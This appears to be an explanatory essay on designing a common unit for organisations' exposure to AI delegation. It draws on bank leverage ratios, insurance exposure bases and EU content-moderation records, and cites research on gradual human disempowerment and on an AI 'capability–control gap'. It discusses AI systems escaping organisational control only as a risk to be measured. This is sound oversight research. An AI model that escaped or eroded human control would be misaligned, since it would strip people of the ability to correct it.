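# Finding a common unit for exposure to AI delegation

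## Money as the unit of bank capital rules, and the case for a unit for AI delegation

Delegation to artificial intelligence (AI) means handing an AI system a task or decision that a person used to handle. A lender may delegate loan approvals, a hospital may delegate the first reading of scans, and a benefits office may delegate claim checks. These tasks are very different, and there is no agreed unit for adding them up, comparing them or limiting them.

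Bank regulators face a similar problem. A bank holds mortgages, company loans, government bonds and promises to lend, and its supervisor wants to know whether together they are too large for the bank's ability to absorb losses. One ratio gives a usable answer because the loans, the losses and the buffer against losses are all measured in money. How that ratio works, and how much of it is convention, matters for anyone who hopes to copy it.

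### A bank's balance sheet and its two ratios

A bank's assets are the loans it has made and the securities it has bought. Its liabilities are customers' deposits and its other borrowing, which together provide most of its funding. The difference between the two is its capital, the part of the funding that belongs to the owners. When borrowers default, the assets lose value and the bank's capital falls by the same amount. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) explains that absorbing losses this way lets the bank stay solvent and keep paying the people it owes. Once the capital is gone, further losses fall on creditors and on the public safety net that protects depositors.

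Capital is a way for a bank to pay for its assets, not cash in a vault. A bank with more capital has borrowed less to make the same loans.

A hypothetical bank has 100 in loans to companies, 100 in home mortgages and 100 in government bonds. Its owners have put in 12 of capital, and depositors and other creditors have supplied the remaining 288. If company borrowers fail to repay 5, the assets fall to 295, the debts stay at 288 and the capital falls to 7. A loss of 12 would reduce the capital to zero.

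The leverage ratio is capital divided by total exposures, with no adjustment for how risky each exposure is. Capital here means what the rules call Tier 1, chiefly common shares and retained profits, which absorb losses while the bank is still in business. This bank's ratio is 12 divided by 300, or 4%. *Leverage ratio*, a standard from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, sets the minimum at 3%. The committee writes international standards, which national regulators put into their own rules. The bank therefore needs 9 in capital and has 3 to spare, so it could borrow and lend another 100 before it reached the minimum.

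A second ratio accounts for risk. Regulators give each kind of asset a risk weight, a percentage by which the bank multiplies the exposure so that riskier assets count for more.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Home mortgages | 100 | 35% | 35 |
| Government bonds | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 300 | | 135 |

Dividing 12 by 135 gives a risk-based ratio of 8.9%. The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets three minimums for this ratio: 4.5% for common equity, 6% for Tier 1 capital and 8% for total capital, which also includes some long-term debt that ranks behind depositors. If all 12 is common equity, the bank meets all three.

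Suppose the bank sells its government bonds and lends the 100 to companies instead. Its leverage ratio stays at 4%, since it still holds 300 in assets. But because company loans carry a higher weight, its risk-weighted total rises to 235 and its risk-based ratio drops to 5.1%, below two of the three minimums. Without weights, as the Congressional Research Service points out, a bank would have a reason to prefer riskier assets, because they pay more and would need no extra capital.

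Regulators also change the weights. Those in the table come from the version of the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* in force from December 2019, which gave loans to unrated companies 100%, bonds of the best-rated governments 0% and home mortgages a flat 35%. The version in force since January 2023 gives an ordinary home mortgage between 20% and 70%, depending on the loan's size relative to the property's value. US rules give most first mortgages 50%. The invented bank would report a ratio of 10% if its mortgages were weighted at 20%, 8% at 50% and 7.1% at 70%, although the mortgages would be equally likely to default in each case.

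### What money does in these rules

A bank can add a mortgage to a government bond without a theory of how the two are alike, because both are measured in money. Applying a risk weight of 35% to one of these amounts still gives an amount of money. The Committee also uses money to combine quite different risks into one total, such as market losses and operational risk, which is the risk of loss from things like failed processes and systems.

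A leverage ratio also has no currency, because it divides money by money. An outsider can compare the ratio of a savings bank in one country with that of a global bank in another. Risk-based ratios are harder to compare, because the public does not know which weight applies to each asset a bank holds.

Most of the figures exist before any regulator asks for them. Banks prepare accounts for their shareholders and creditors, outside auditors check them, and the Committee's exposure measure (the denominator of the leverage ratio) "generally follows gross accounting values". Using these figures saves work and discourages cheating, because a bank that understated its loans to look safer to its supervisor would also look smaller to its investors.

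Bank capital rules measure losses and the capital that absorbs them in the same unit, which is the feature hardest to reproduce elsewhere. A loan loss of 5 reduces capital by 5. A leverage ratio of 4% therefore means that the bank can lose 4% of its assets before its owners have nothing left, and this meaning does not depend on the rules. Regulators and bankers agree on what the ratio is a percentage of, even though they argue over whether 3% is high enough.

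A ratio like this can also trigger regulatory action. In the United States the minimum for the basic leverage ratio is 4%, which is exactly where the invented bank is. One more unit of loss would leave it with 11 in capital against 299 in assets, or 3.7%, and it would become "undercapitalized". It would then be barred from paying dividends, have 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and face limits on growth. Congress set up this scheme in 1991. It had already given regulators explicit authority over capital levels in November 1983, in response to a federal appeals court ruling that year that weak capital alone did not justify a cease-and-desist order against a bank.

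### How much of the exposure figure is constructed

For a plain loan, the exposure is close to a figure anyone could look up: the amount lent and not yet repaid, less any write-offs. For other kinds of exposure, regulators have to construct the figure.

Promises are the clearest case, as when a bank grants a company a credit line of 50. The bank has lent nothing yet, so its balance sheet does not change, but the company may draw the money on the day it gets into trouble. The Committee counts such off-balance-sheet items by applying a conversion factor, a number that turns an amount of one thing into an equivalent amount of another. The factor for an ordinary commitment to lend is 40%, so the credit line counts as 20 and the invented bank's leverage ratio falls from 4% to 3.75%. The factor is 100% for a guarantee of somebody else's debt and 10% for a commitment that the bank can cancel at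 any time without notice. For cancellable commitments, the Committee tells national supervisors to consider whether banks could cancel in practice and to raise the factor if not.

These percentages are judgements, and regulators have changed them. Under the older credit-risk rules, a commitment of up to one year converted at 20%, a longer one at 50%, and a freely cancellable one at 0%. *PRIMER*, Gulija's introduction to the subject, explains that the leverage ratio used the same factors with a floor of 10%. The change in factors alone moves a six-month credit line of 50 from 10 to 20, and a two-year line of the same size from 25 to 20, even if the borrowers behave exactly as before.

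Derivatives take even more calculation to express as a single amount. A derivative is a contract whose value follows the price of something else, such as an interest rate or a currency. It may be worth nothing on the day the bank signs it and cost a great deal later, so its value in the accounts is a poor guide to how much the bank could lose. The Committee starts with the replacement cost, roughly what the bank would lose today if the other party failed. It adds an estimate of how far that cost could grow, the potential future exposure, and multiplies the sum by 1.4. A contract with a replacement cost of 3 and a potential future exposure of 2 enters the total as 7. The Basel Committee's *Basel III leverage ratio framework and disclosure requirements* (2014) had no such multiplier and calculated potential future exposure as a set percentage of the contract's face value. If a bank sells protection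 against a borrower's default, the Committee in principle also adds the full face amount, reasoning that the bank now bears much the same risk as if it had made the loan.

Accounting choices also affect the figures a bank reports. Some of the Committee's detailed rules are meant to cancel these differences out, for instance when one bank records a purchase on the day of the deal and another on the day it pays. Other differences remain, and they can affect capital as well as exposures. When interest rates rise, older bonds lose market value even if the bank sells nothing. US rules made the largest banks count these unrealised losses in their capital for bonds held as available for sale, and gave other banks a one-time chance to leave them out. If the invented bank's bonds fell from 100 to 96 and it had to count the loss, it would report capital of 8 and a leverage ratio of 2.7%, below the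 Basel minimum. If it had chosen to leave such losses out, it could still report capital of 12.

Exemptions can also change the ratio. During the pandemic, US regulators excluded Treasury bonds and deposits at the Federal Reserve from large banks' exposure totals until March 2021. If the same exemption applied to the invented bank and its bonds were Treasuries, its ratio would rise from 4% to 6% with no change in what it owned. The Basel standard permits a narrower exemption, for central bank reserves in exceptional circumstances, and requires a country that uses it to raise the minimum ratio to compensate.

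A percentage means little without its denominator. All banks under the general rules must meet a basic leverage ratio, which excludes off-balance-sheet items and has a minimum of 4%. Large US banks face a supplementary leverage ratio, which includes those items and has a minimum of 3%. The 3% minimum is the stricter of the two, and regulators originally estimated that it was equivalent, on average, to a basic ratio of 4.3%.

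Banks also change their behavior in response to how exposure is defined. The Basel Committee warns supervisors about transactions that reduce the exposure measure without reducing the underlying borrowing. Examples include structures that move assets off the balance sheet, and banks switching from trading on their own account to acting as agents because agents get better treatment. Gulija concludes that successive refinements and national options have made the ratio less simple and less comparable, although simplicity and comparability were the reasons for having it.

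The leverage ratio is central to bank regulation and rests partly on convention, but it is not arbitrary. Its conventions extend a large core of amounts that somebody actually lent or paid, so a poor conversion factor for credit lines distorts the total but leaves it meaningful. This example weakens the objection that any measure of delegation would rest on convention, though such a measure would need a comparably solid core.

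### Why regulators added the leverage ratio after 2008

Before the financial crisis, the Basel minimum standard relied on the risk-based ratio alone, which can miss a rise in leverage. If the invented bank borrows another 300 to buy government bonds, which have a weight of 0%, its risk-weighted total stays at 135 and its risk-based ratio at 8.9%. But its assets double to 600 and its leverage ratio falls to 2%, so a 2% loss on its assets would wipe out its capital.

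Some real banks were in this position. Constancio (2017), then vice-president of the European Central Bank, recalled that on the eve of the crisis a few significant European banks had leverage ratios of only 1.5% to 2%, while their risk-based ratios were well above the required 8%. Constancio attributed this to the "magic" of the internal models that banks used to calculate their own risk weights. Swissinfo reported a speech in which Philipp Hildebrand of the Swiss National Bank said that UBS and Credit Suisse had been among the world's best-capitalised large international banks by risk-based measures. UBS needed a state rescue in 2008. Hildebrand called a limit on leverage a "safety valve" that could have softened the crisis, but did not claim that it would have prevented it.

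The weights had failed on securities made from bundles of mortgages. These securities carried high credit ratings and correspondingly low weights, and banks bought them partly because they paid more than other assets with the same weight. Whenever a weight covers a range of assets, a bank earns most by picking the riskiest in the range, so banks put more money into the assets whose risk the weights understate. When the mortgage securities lost far more than anyone had allowed for, many banks were exposed to the same mistake at once.

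According to the Basel Committee, at the height of the crisis markets forced banks to cut their borrowing in a way that drove asset prices down further, which caused more losses and reduced both bank capital and the supply of credit. In *Banking on leverage*, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, Stefan Ingves accepted that the risk-based framework had not effectively limited leverage, and that banks with apparently healthy ratios had needed support once the market stopped believing their risk assessments. Gulija adds that in some statistical studies the cruder leverage ratio predicted bank failures in a crisis better than the risk-based ratio.

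The Committee kept the risk weights and added the leverage ratio as a "backstop", a limit that still holds if the weights turn out to be wrong. A measure that ignores risk will always penalise some harmless activity, which creates lasting pressure to soften it. In 2024 a stricter American version of the ratio was the tightest constraint on five of the eight largest US banking groups, and regulators argued that it was discouraging them from safe, low-profit business such as dealing in Treasury bonds. In 2025 the regulators cut the requirement for those groups from 5% to between 3.5% and 4.25%. The Congressional Research Service notes that lower capital could make the same banks more likely to fail.

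### Delegation, gradual disempowerment and the wish for one number

Delegation is narrower than the use of AI. A loan officer who has an AI system polish a refusal letter has delegated some of the wording but still decides about the loan. If the system turns the applicant down and the letter goes out without anyone considering the case, the lender has delegated the decision. A regulator would care about delegation exposure, which is how much an organisation, a sector or a society would be affected if what it has delegated went wrong or escaped its control.

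One concern is that AI systems make mistakes, so an organisation that delegates more to them has more to lose. The case for watching total delegation, as well as each system, comes largely from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper's concern is that humans could slowly lose influence over society as AI replaces people in its institutions, even if no AI system rebels or schemes.

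Their argument starts by asking why economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without people. Wages have made up around 60% of US national income for over a century, so firms have had to pay people, and people have had money to spend on what they want. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, and human soldiers can refuse its orders. If AI takes over the work, the influence people have without trying fades, and deliberate influence becomes harder to exercise. For example, a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters.

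Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push organisations in this direction. A company that insists on strict human oversight will be slower and more expensive than a rival that lets AI systems decide, and may lose its market. States face similar pressure from other states. Problems in one sphere can then spread to the others, as when companies spend the profits of automation on lobbying for rules that favour more of it. In the milder version of the scenario, people grow richer in absolute terms while they lose influence, so the usual economic statistics would look excellent throughout.

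This argument about incentives leaves open how fast the process would run. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) offers a mechanism-based critique of two such scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A regulator has reason to measure delegation without first settling the dispute, because a yearly record of how much institutions delegate is one of the few things that could help show who is right. Kulveit and colleagues also call for indicators of this sort, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and AI's share of national output.

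The experience of 2008 suggests why a single number would be more useful than a file of separate assessments. A supervisor who reviews AI systems case by case and finds each acceptable is in roughly the same position as a bank supervisor who saw strong risk-based capital ratios in 2006. The individual judgements may all err in the same direction, and they do not show how large the total exposure has become. A crude sum that does not depend on those judgements would act as a check on them. It would also let a regulator compare how much hospitals and lenders delegate, and set in advance a level that requires action. Because competition pushes firms to delegate, a limit that applied to all of them could let them hold back without falling behind their rivals, which no firm can ensure on its own.

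Finance may still be a poor model. Bank supervisors started with a unit that everyone already used, whereas a wrongly refused benefit and a missed tumour have no common price. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of the systems they want to measure lack external reference points. They also concede that limits on AI influence would mostly be stopgaps, and that costlier limits would give firms more reason to evade them. A bank's losses also come out of its capital, and it is far from obvious what an organisation would hold in reserve against a failed delegation.

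## What a measure of delegation has to capture, and the tests it must pass

We can apply every candidate unit to the same invented lender, hospital and benefits office. AI takes part in every decision about a loan, a scan or a claim. It makes some of these decisions alone, and in the rest it recommends an answer that a person then reviews.

| Organisation | Decisions a year | Made by AI alone | Recommended by AI, reviewed by a person |
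|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Hospital | 200,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| Benefits office | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

A regulator would have to decide what to compare before comparing the three. Much of the existing data on AI at work covers more than delegation, and people often worry about outcomes of AI that delegation may or may not lead to.

### What AI could do and what people have handed over

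*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) sorts the research on AI and occupations into four layers, each roughly contained in the one before. Capability is what AI could technically do, which at the hospital means every kind of scan that some model could read. Availability covers the tasks that existing tools can handle, such as reading scans for which a vendor sells a product. Observed use is what people do with those tools. Delegated work is what people have committed to AI by building AI into how a job gets done, which at the hospital includes the 40,000 scans on which AI decides alone.

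The outer layers can be far larger than the inner ones. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Massenkoff and McCrory, which found that people used Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for far fewer of an occupation's activities than estimates of capability had predicted. Even use is too broad a measure for a regulator. A survey of use would give 100% for all three organisations in the table and miss the difference between a lender that reviews one application in ten and a hospital that reviews four scans in five.

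Usage logs are more detailed than surveys, but Lee and colleagues see two problems with them. A session can cover several tasks or only part of one. Prompting also takes so little effort that the same log entry could come from someone trying the system out of curiosity or someone who relies on it every day. They instead analysed about 888,000 instruction files from the code-sharing site GitHub. People write these files so that an AI agent will carry out a particular job, and writing one is a deliberate decision to delegate. The resulting index compares delegation across occupations but does not measure its absolute amount. The files also don't show how often the routines run or whether anyone checks the results, and a regulator would need to know both.

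### Delegation, dependence and loss of power

An organisation can delegate a great deal to an AI system without depending on it. Two lenders could both match the first row of the table, with 900,000 decisions delegated each. If one has kept enough loan officers to take the work back within a week, while the other has dismissed them and stopped training new ones, only the second would be stuck if the system failed. Loss of power would go further than dependence, since managers, courts and legislators would no longer be able to change how the system decides.

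Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, keep these conditions apart. They argue that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may still hold effective decision rights, be able to replace the system and run institutions that can revise the arrangement. On the route to permanent disempowerment, meaningful human agency also erodes and the realistic means of restoring it disappear. Each step needs its own evidence. A rise in the hospital's 40,000 would be evidence only that more decisions had been transferred to AI.

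Sienicki and Sienicki also sketch a quantity that resembles a bank's margin of safety. Their "capability–control gap" is what AI systems can do that matters, minus society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. They concede that neither term has an agreed numerical measure, so the gap is still a concept and cannot be calculated as a bank's capital after losses can.

A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, uses the distinction to object to many proposals for tracking gradual disempowerment. If everyone used AI to write all of their code, a measure of adoption would reach its maximum, but programmers might just be more productive. The post suggests combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with the people concerned. It also lists other signs of disempowerment, such as people becoming less able to predict how a system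 will behave, reporting that they feel disempowered, or approving AI decisions without really examining them. An investigator could test for the last of these by planting errors. Formal control alone is a poor guide, since someone given a remote control for the universe but no explanation of its buttons has gained little power.

Kulveit and colleagues also recognise the difficulty of distinguishing AI that usefully extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), making this distinction is the first of their research priorities.

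Some evidence suggests that heavy use of AI and loss of power do not always go together. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude on whether each could lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions that went against their values. Under their definition, a person who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation has lost a skill but no power. The most common severe problem, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users gave a thumbs-up to the more worrying conversations at a higher rate than to conversations in general, so satisfaction was an unreliable signal.

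The study is a limited guide for regulators. Sharma and colleagues rated the potential for harm, mostly without seeing what users did afterwards. They also studied individuals chatting with an assistant, but a claimant whom the benefits office turns down by machine may never have chatted with any AI system.

### An attempt to separate the two by formula

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, try to use arithmetic to distinguish amplification from delegation. In amplification, a person and an AI system together do better than either could alone, and the person keeps their own ability. They use "cognitive delegation" more narrowly than delegation in general, to mean that the person hands over the reasoning and gradually gets worse at it.

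Di Santi and Florida's method requires three scores on the same task, for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In their example, an engineer diagnosing faults is right 70% of the time, the AI 80%, and the pair 92%. The amplification index is the pair's gain over the better solo score, as a fraction of that score: (0.92 − 0.80) / 0.80, or 0.15. The dependency ratio is the AI's solo score divided by the pair's score: 0.80 / 0.92, or 0.87. The positive index means that working together helps, but the dependency ratio falls between 0.8 and 1, which they treat as a sign that the AI dominates.

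The dependency ratio has a serious flaw as a measure of delegation, because it can be higher for someone who delegates nothing than for someone who delegates everything. If the engineer ignored the AI completely, the combined score would be the engineer's own 0.70, and the ratio would be 0.80 / 0.70, or 1.14. If the engineer accepted every answer from the AI, the ratio would be exactly 1. Similarly, in Di Santi and Florida's computer simulation, the ratio averaged 1.48 for simulated people who made minimal use of AI and 1.00 for those who delegated everything. They explain that a ratio above 1 means the person and the AI together are doing worse than the AI would alone. That is a reasonable reading, but a regulator would have to know how the work was shared before interpreting the number.

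Another of their measures, the "drift rate", bears more directly on dependence. It is the change over time in a person's unaided score, taken from periodic tests with the AI switched off. If the unaided score of the hospital's radiologists fell from 90% to 84% over two years, their drift rate would be −3 percentage points a year, a sign that the hospital was losing its ability to take the work back.

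A drift rate measures how fast skill is declining, not how far it has declined. Full delegation left the simulated people with minimal skill, yet their average drift rate at the end of one set of runs was −0.0004, negligible next to its standard deviation of 0.0039, presumably because they had little skill left to lose. The simulation is also not evidence of how fast real skills fade, because its designers chose that rate.

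These measures could help a hospital decide how its radiologists should work with AI. They cannot provide a common unit because each score is specific to one task, and diagnostic accuracy cannot be added to the quality of loan decisions.

The objection about empowerment still shows that a total of delegated work does not measure lost power, just as a bank's total lending does not measure its bad loans. Bank supervisors count the good loans as well, because loans that look good can fail together. Similarly, a delegation that everybody welcomes leaves an organisation exposed if the system goes wrong or escapes the organisation's control. A regulator could therefore count all delegation and collect separate evidence on dependence and on who can still make decisions.

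### What makes a quantity add up

It is easy to take for granted that amounts of money can be added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes how nineteenth- and early twentieth-century theorists worked out what addition requires. People must be able to order the things they measure and combine them in a way that behaves like addition. Rods meet both conditions because anyone can lay two side by side to see which is longer, or end to end to make a rod whose length is the sum. Weights on a balance work the same way.

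Many useful numbers fail these tests. An object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Density is mass divided by volume, and mixing two liquids does not produce one with the sum of their densities. The percentage of decisions made by AI is also a ratio, so percentages can't be added this way either. A score from 1 to 7 for how autonomously each AI system works would also fail. It might rank the systems correctly, but there would be no reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 was as large as the step from 6 to 7.

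Delegated decisions are easy to add but hard to rank by exposure. The lender's 900,000 decisions and the hospital's 40,000 make 940,000. Nobody has a way to weigh ten refused loans against one missed tumour, so the total is a correct count that may still be useless as a measure of exposure.

Additivity depends on the measuring procedure, so a quantity that does not add today may do so once somebody finds a suitable procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of electrical resistance, which has no parts to lay end to end. The resistances of two resistors add when they are connected in series, but in parallel the total is smaller than either resistance alone. Delegation might also add differently depending on how the systems are connected. The sum of the decisions made by the lender, the hospital and the benefits office would be the same whether they used separate AI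 models or shared one. But separate models may fail at different times, while a fault in a shared model could hit all three at once, a danger that Sienicki and Sienicki also raise.

### How insurers choose what to count

Insurers face a practical version of the same problem, because they have to charge more to customers who bring more risk. They choose an exposure base, a unit such as payroll or sales, and multiply the number of units by a price per unit. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for actuaries, gives three criteria for the base: it should be directly proportional to expected loss, be practical, and take account of what the industry already uses.

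With a proportional measure, two units should bring twice the expected loss of one, all else being equal. Payroll works fairly well for insurance against workplace injuries, since a firm that hires more people or lengthens their hours increases both its payroll and its risk. House value works less well for home insurance, because a $200,000 house may not bring twice the expected loss of a $100,000 house. US insurers therefore typically count each year of cover on a house as one unit and use the house's value to adjust the price.

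A practical base is objective, cheap to obtain and easy to verify. Drivers who declare their annual mileage have a reason to understate it, so car insurers have usually counted the years each car is insured. Werner and Modlin note that devices in vehicles can now record the distance, and that some long-haul trucking insurers charge by the mile. Logs from AI systems might similarly record delegated work, provided outsiders could trust them.

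Sometimes the accurate base and the practical one are different. For insurance against injuries from faulty products, the number of products in use would be the natural choice, but few manufacturers know it. Insurers use sales instead, which works better for coffee, which is drunk soon after it is sold, than for lawnmowers, which last for years. *Exposure Bases Revisited* (Bouska, 1989) gives the extreme case of a manufacturer that has closed and has no sales, but whose old products still injure people. An annual count of AI decisions would have the same problem. If the lender switched its system off, next year's count would be zero, but this year's 900,000 decisions would still be in effect.

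Bouska adds that the base should be hard for both insurers and customers to manipulate. When competition was fierce, some underwriters found it easier to enter a low estimate of the customer's exposure than to justify a discount. AI regulators should expect the same pressure on any figure that vendors and their customers both want to keep small.

### Six tests for a unit

These ideas, together with what a regulator needs from a total, lead to six tests.

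| The unit should | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| Add up across organisations | The lender's 90% and the hospital's 20% do not make 110% of anything. |
| Stay the same when work is merely re-described | The lender logs each application as three decisions, and its total triples. |
| Mean the same in different sectors | One "decision" is a small loan at the lender and a possible tumour at the hospital. |
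| Rise with potential harm | The hospital's AI switches from wrist X-rays to cancer scans, and the count stays at 40,000. |
| Be checkable by an outsider | Only the benefits office can say how far its staff rely on the AI's recommendations. |
| Be costly to game | A clerk at the lender clicks "approve" on every AI decision, and the lender reports that AI made none alone. |

The re-description test allows a uniform change of scale. Converting inches to centimetres multiplies every length by 2.54, so the ratio between any two lengths stays the same. But if the lender splits each of its decisions into three and the hospital does not, the comparison between them changes even though the work is the same.

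No unit is likely to pass every test perfectly. Bank regulators accept that the leverage ratio ignores risk, and insurers have made similar compromises. For example, payroll is an imperfect measure of exposure to workplace injuries, because two building firms can expect the same injuries but have different payrolls if one pays union wages. In the 1980s, both employers and unions proposed counting hours worked instead. The industry kept payroll, partly because it was easier to verify, and adjusted the pricing rules for the firms that had been paying too much.

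Insurance is least encouraging on the test of comparison across sectors, because insurers use different units for different kinds of cover. Bouska lists occupied beds and outpatient visits for hospitals' malpractice cover, dollars of debt for credit insurance and the number of objects for boilers. For general liability alone, the insurance publisher IRMI lists revenue, payroll, floor area, customer numbers and units sold. For the three invented organisations, this approach might mean counting debt at the lender, beds at the hospital and staff at the benefits office.

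A single base within a sector is more realistic. In 1986 the Insurance Services Office, which prepares standard policies for US insurers, began moving most general liability cover to gross sales for shops and manufacturers and to payroll for contractors. Underwriters had previously needed payroll, receipts, total contract cost and several other figures to price cover for a small contractor. The new system was simpler to administer, but it caused such large jumps in some premiums that the Office phased them in over five years. Bouska did not settle whether sales would follow a shop's risk better than floor area, which had been the main base for shops. A busier shop has higher sales and more customers who might slip on the floor, but a shop selling expensive shoes can match a discount store's sales with far fewer customers.

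Insurers can use different bases because they convert each one to money by multiplying it by the expected loss per unit. A hospital with 300 occupied beds and an expected loss of $4,000 per bed has a total expected loss of $1.2 million. A factory with a payroll of $50 million and an expected loss of $2 per $100 of payroll has a total of $1 million, which brings the combined figure to $2.2 million. These per-unit losses are invented, but insurers can estimate real ones from years of claims. A regulator has no comparable record for most delegated decisions, and a gradual loss of human influence would not produce claims at all.

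The closest precedent in insurance may be the cover that companies buy for their directors and officers in case they are sued over how they run the business. Bouska lists fifteen factors that might affect the risk, from changes in the share price to the response to past takeover offers, and doubts that the list is complete. Even the most obvious unit, the number of directors, fails, because a company with twice as many probably does not have twice the exposure. Bouska suggests that insurers were reluctant to offer this cover at the time partly because they had found no meaningful unit for it.

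## Counting the share of decisions made by AI

The most direct way to measure delegation is to count an organisation's decisions and find the share that AI makes. Kulveit and colleagues include such a share among the indicators they call for. To calculate it, someone has to define "decision" and "automated", then count all decisions and the automated ones over the same period.

For the three invented organisations, each loan application, scan or benefit claim can count as one decision. A decision can count as automated if AI makes it and no person reviews it before it takes effect.

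| Organisation | Automated decisions | All decisions | Share automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 900,000 | 1,000,000 | 90% |
| Hospital | 40,000 | 200,000 | 20% |
| Benefits office | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| All three | 990,000 | 1,300,000 | 76.2% |

The share of decisions made by AI is easy to understand, and an organisation may already have the counts of automated and total decisions in its software logs. Like a bank's leverage ratio, the share also lets a regulator compare organisations of different sizes. But it depends heavily on the definition of "automated", and would always be 100% if AI's recommendations counted too.

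### Combining the shares

A regulator who wants one figure for the group can calculate it in two ways. Pooling the decisions gives 990,000 automated decisions out of 1,300,000, or 76.2%. Averaging the three shares gives (90% + 20% + 50%) / 3, or 53.3%.

The results differ because pooling weights each organisation by the number of decisions it makes, while averaging weights all organisations equally. The lender makes 77% of all the decisions, so it pulls the pooled figure close to its own 90%. In the simple average, it has a weight of only a third. The pooled share is the chance that AI alone made a decision picked at random, whereas the average describes the share of decisions that a typical organisation leaves to AI alone.

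The pooled share can be misleading about trends. Suppose that next year AI's share of decisions rises to 92% at the lender, 25% at the hospital and 55% at the benefits office, but demand for loans falls and the lender handles only 500,000 applications. AI would then make 565,000 of the group's 800,000 decisions, or 70.6%. The pooled share would have dropped by more than five percentage points even though every organisation delegated a larger part of its work.

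The simple average would rise to 57.3% in that year, which is closer to what happened. But it is easy to manipulate. If the lender moved its 100,000 reviewed applications into a subsidiary, the group would consist of four organisations with shares of 100%, 0%, 20% and 50%. The average would fall from 53.3% to 42.5%, even though the same staff and AI system would be handling the same applications.

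### Splitting and padding the count

The lender could also change its automated share by changing what it logs. Its staff make many small, unrecorded choices, such as which template to use for a letter or whether to return a call today. Suppose the lender starts logging 600,000 of these choices a year as human decisions. AI still decides 900,000 applications, and nothing changes for loan applicants, but the logged total is now 1,600,000. The lender's automated share therefore falls from 90% to 56.25%, and the pooled share for the three organisations falls from 76.2% to 52.1%.

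Splitting AI's decisions has the opposite effect. If the lender logs each automated application as three decisions (identity, affordability and interest rate), AI makes 2,700,000 of 2,800,000 decisions, or 96.4%.

An auditor might try to prevent this by requiring the lender to split human and AI decisions in the same way. If the lender split every application into three decisions, its own share would stay at 90%. But it would then account for 3,000,000 of the group's 3,300,000 decisions, and the pooled share would rise to 84.5%. To avoid this, all the organisations in the total would have to split their work equally finely, and it is hard to say what that would mean for a loan and a scan.

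AI agents make the problem worse because they carry out a task in a series of steps, such as looking up a credit record, asking the applicant for a payslip and checking the reply. If the lender used an agent that took 40 steps per application and logged each as a decision, AI's share would be 99.7%. A small change in the agent's design could add or remove millions of logged decisions a year.

A bank that wants a better leverage ratio has to raise capital or cut its exposures as the rules define them. An organisation can lower its share of decisions made by AI simply by recording more human decisions, although a clerk's choice of letter template does nothing to offset the harm from a wrongly refused loan. The total number of automated decisions is harder to lower this way, because logging extra human choices leaves the lender's total at 900,000. That total still changes if one decision is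 split into several.

The best defence is to tie the count to an event that someone outside the organisation can confirm. An applicant knows they applied for one loan, and a claimant knows they made one claim. A regulator could require organisations to count one decision per application, claim or scan, however many steps each decision takes. This would make the lender's figures comparable from year to year. It would not help with work that has no natural case to count, such as managing a hospital's staff or maintaining a lender's software. A loan would also still count as much as a cancer scan unless the regulator weighted them differently.

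### The EU's records of moderation decisions

The European Union (EU) is running the largest trial of this kind of count. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms that remove or restrict a user's content to give that user a statement of reasons. As Papaevangelou and Votta explain in *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025), the statement must disclose any automation used to find the content or decide what to do about it. Platforms send these statements to a public database run by the European Commission, the EU's executive.

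The platforms also publish summary reports on their moderation, and the largest must do so twice a year. These reports used to vary in format and categories. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), platforms now fill in a common template whose categories match the database, so outsiders can check one source against the other.

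In principle, this is close to what a regulator of delegation would want. The unit is tied to an event that affects an identifiable user, a law requires platforms to disclose automation, and there are two sets of figures to compare.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight platforms' summary reports with all 630 million records the platforms sent to the database for the second half of 2025, the first period under the new template. The platforms were Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube.

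In the database, TikTok marked 91% of its records as fully automated and X marked almost none. But X reported making practically all of its decisions without automation on the same day that the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. X also sent records only about illegal content, and almost all of them concerned synthetic media.

Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, described extensive automated moderation in their summary reports but marked no records in the database as fully automated. Pinterest marked 99% of its records as partially automated decisions about content that it had found without automation, but in its summary report it gave a very high share of solely automated actions.

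The platforms' totals allow an estimate of the pooled share in the database. TikTok's 91% comes to about 154 million records, or 24% of the 630 million. Even if every record from YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn were fully automated, along with the few unaccounted for at Pinterest and X, the share would reach only about 33%. But if Pinterest's partially automated records counted as automated, as its own summary report suggests they might, the share across all eight platforms would be at least 51%, more than double the 24% from TikTok alone.

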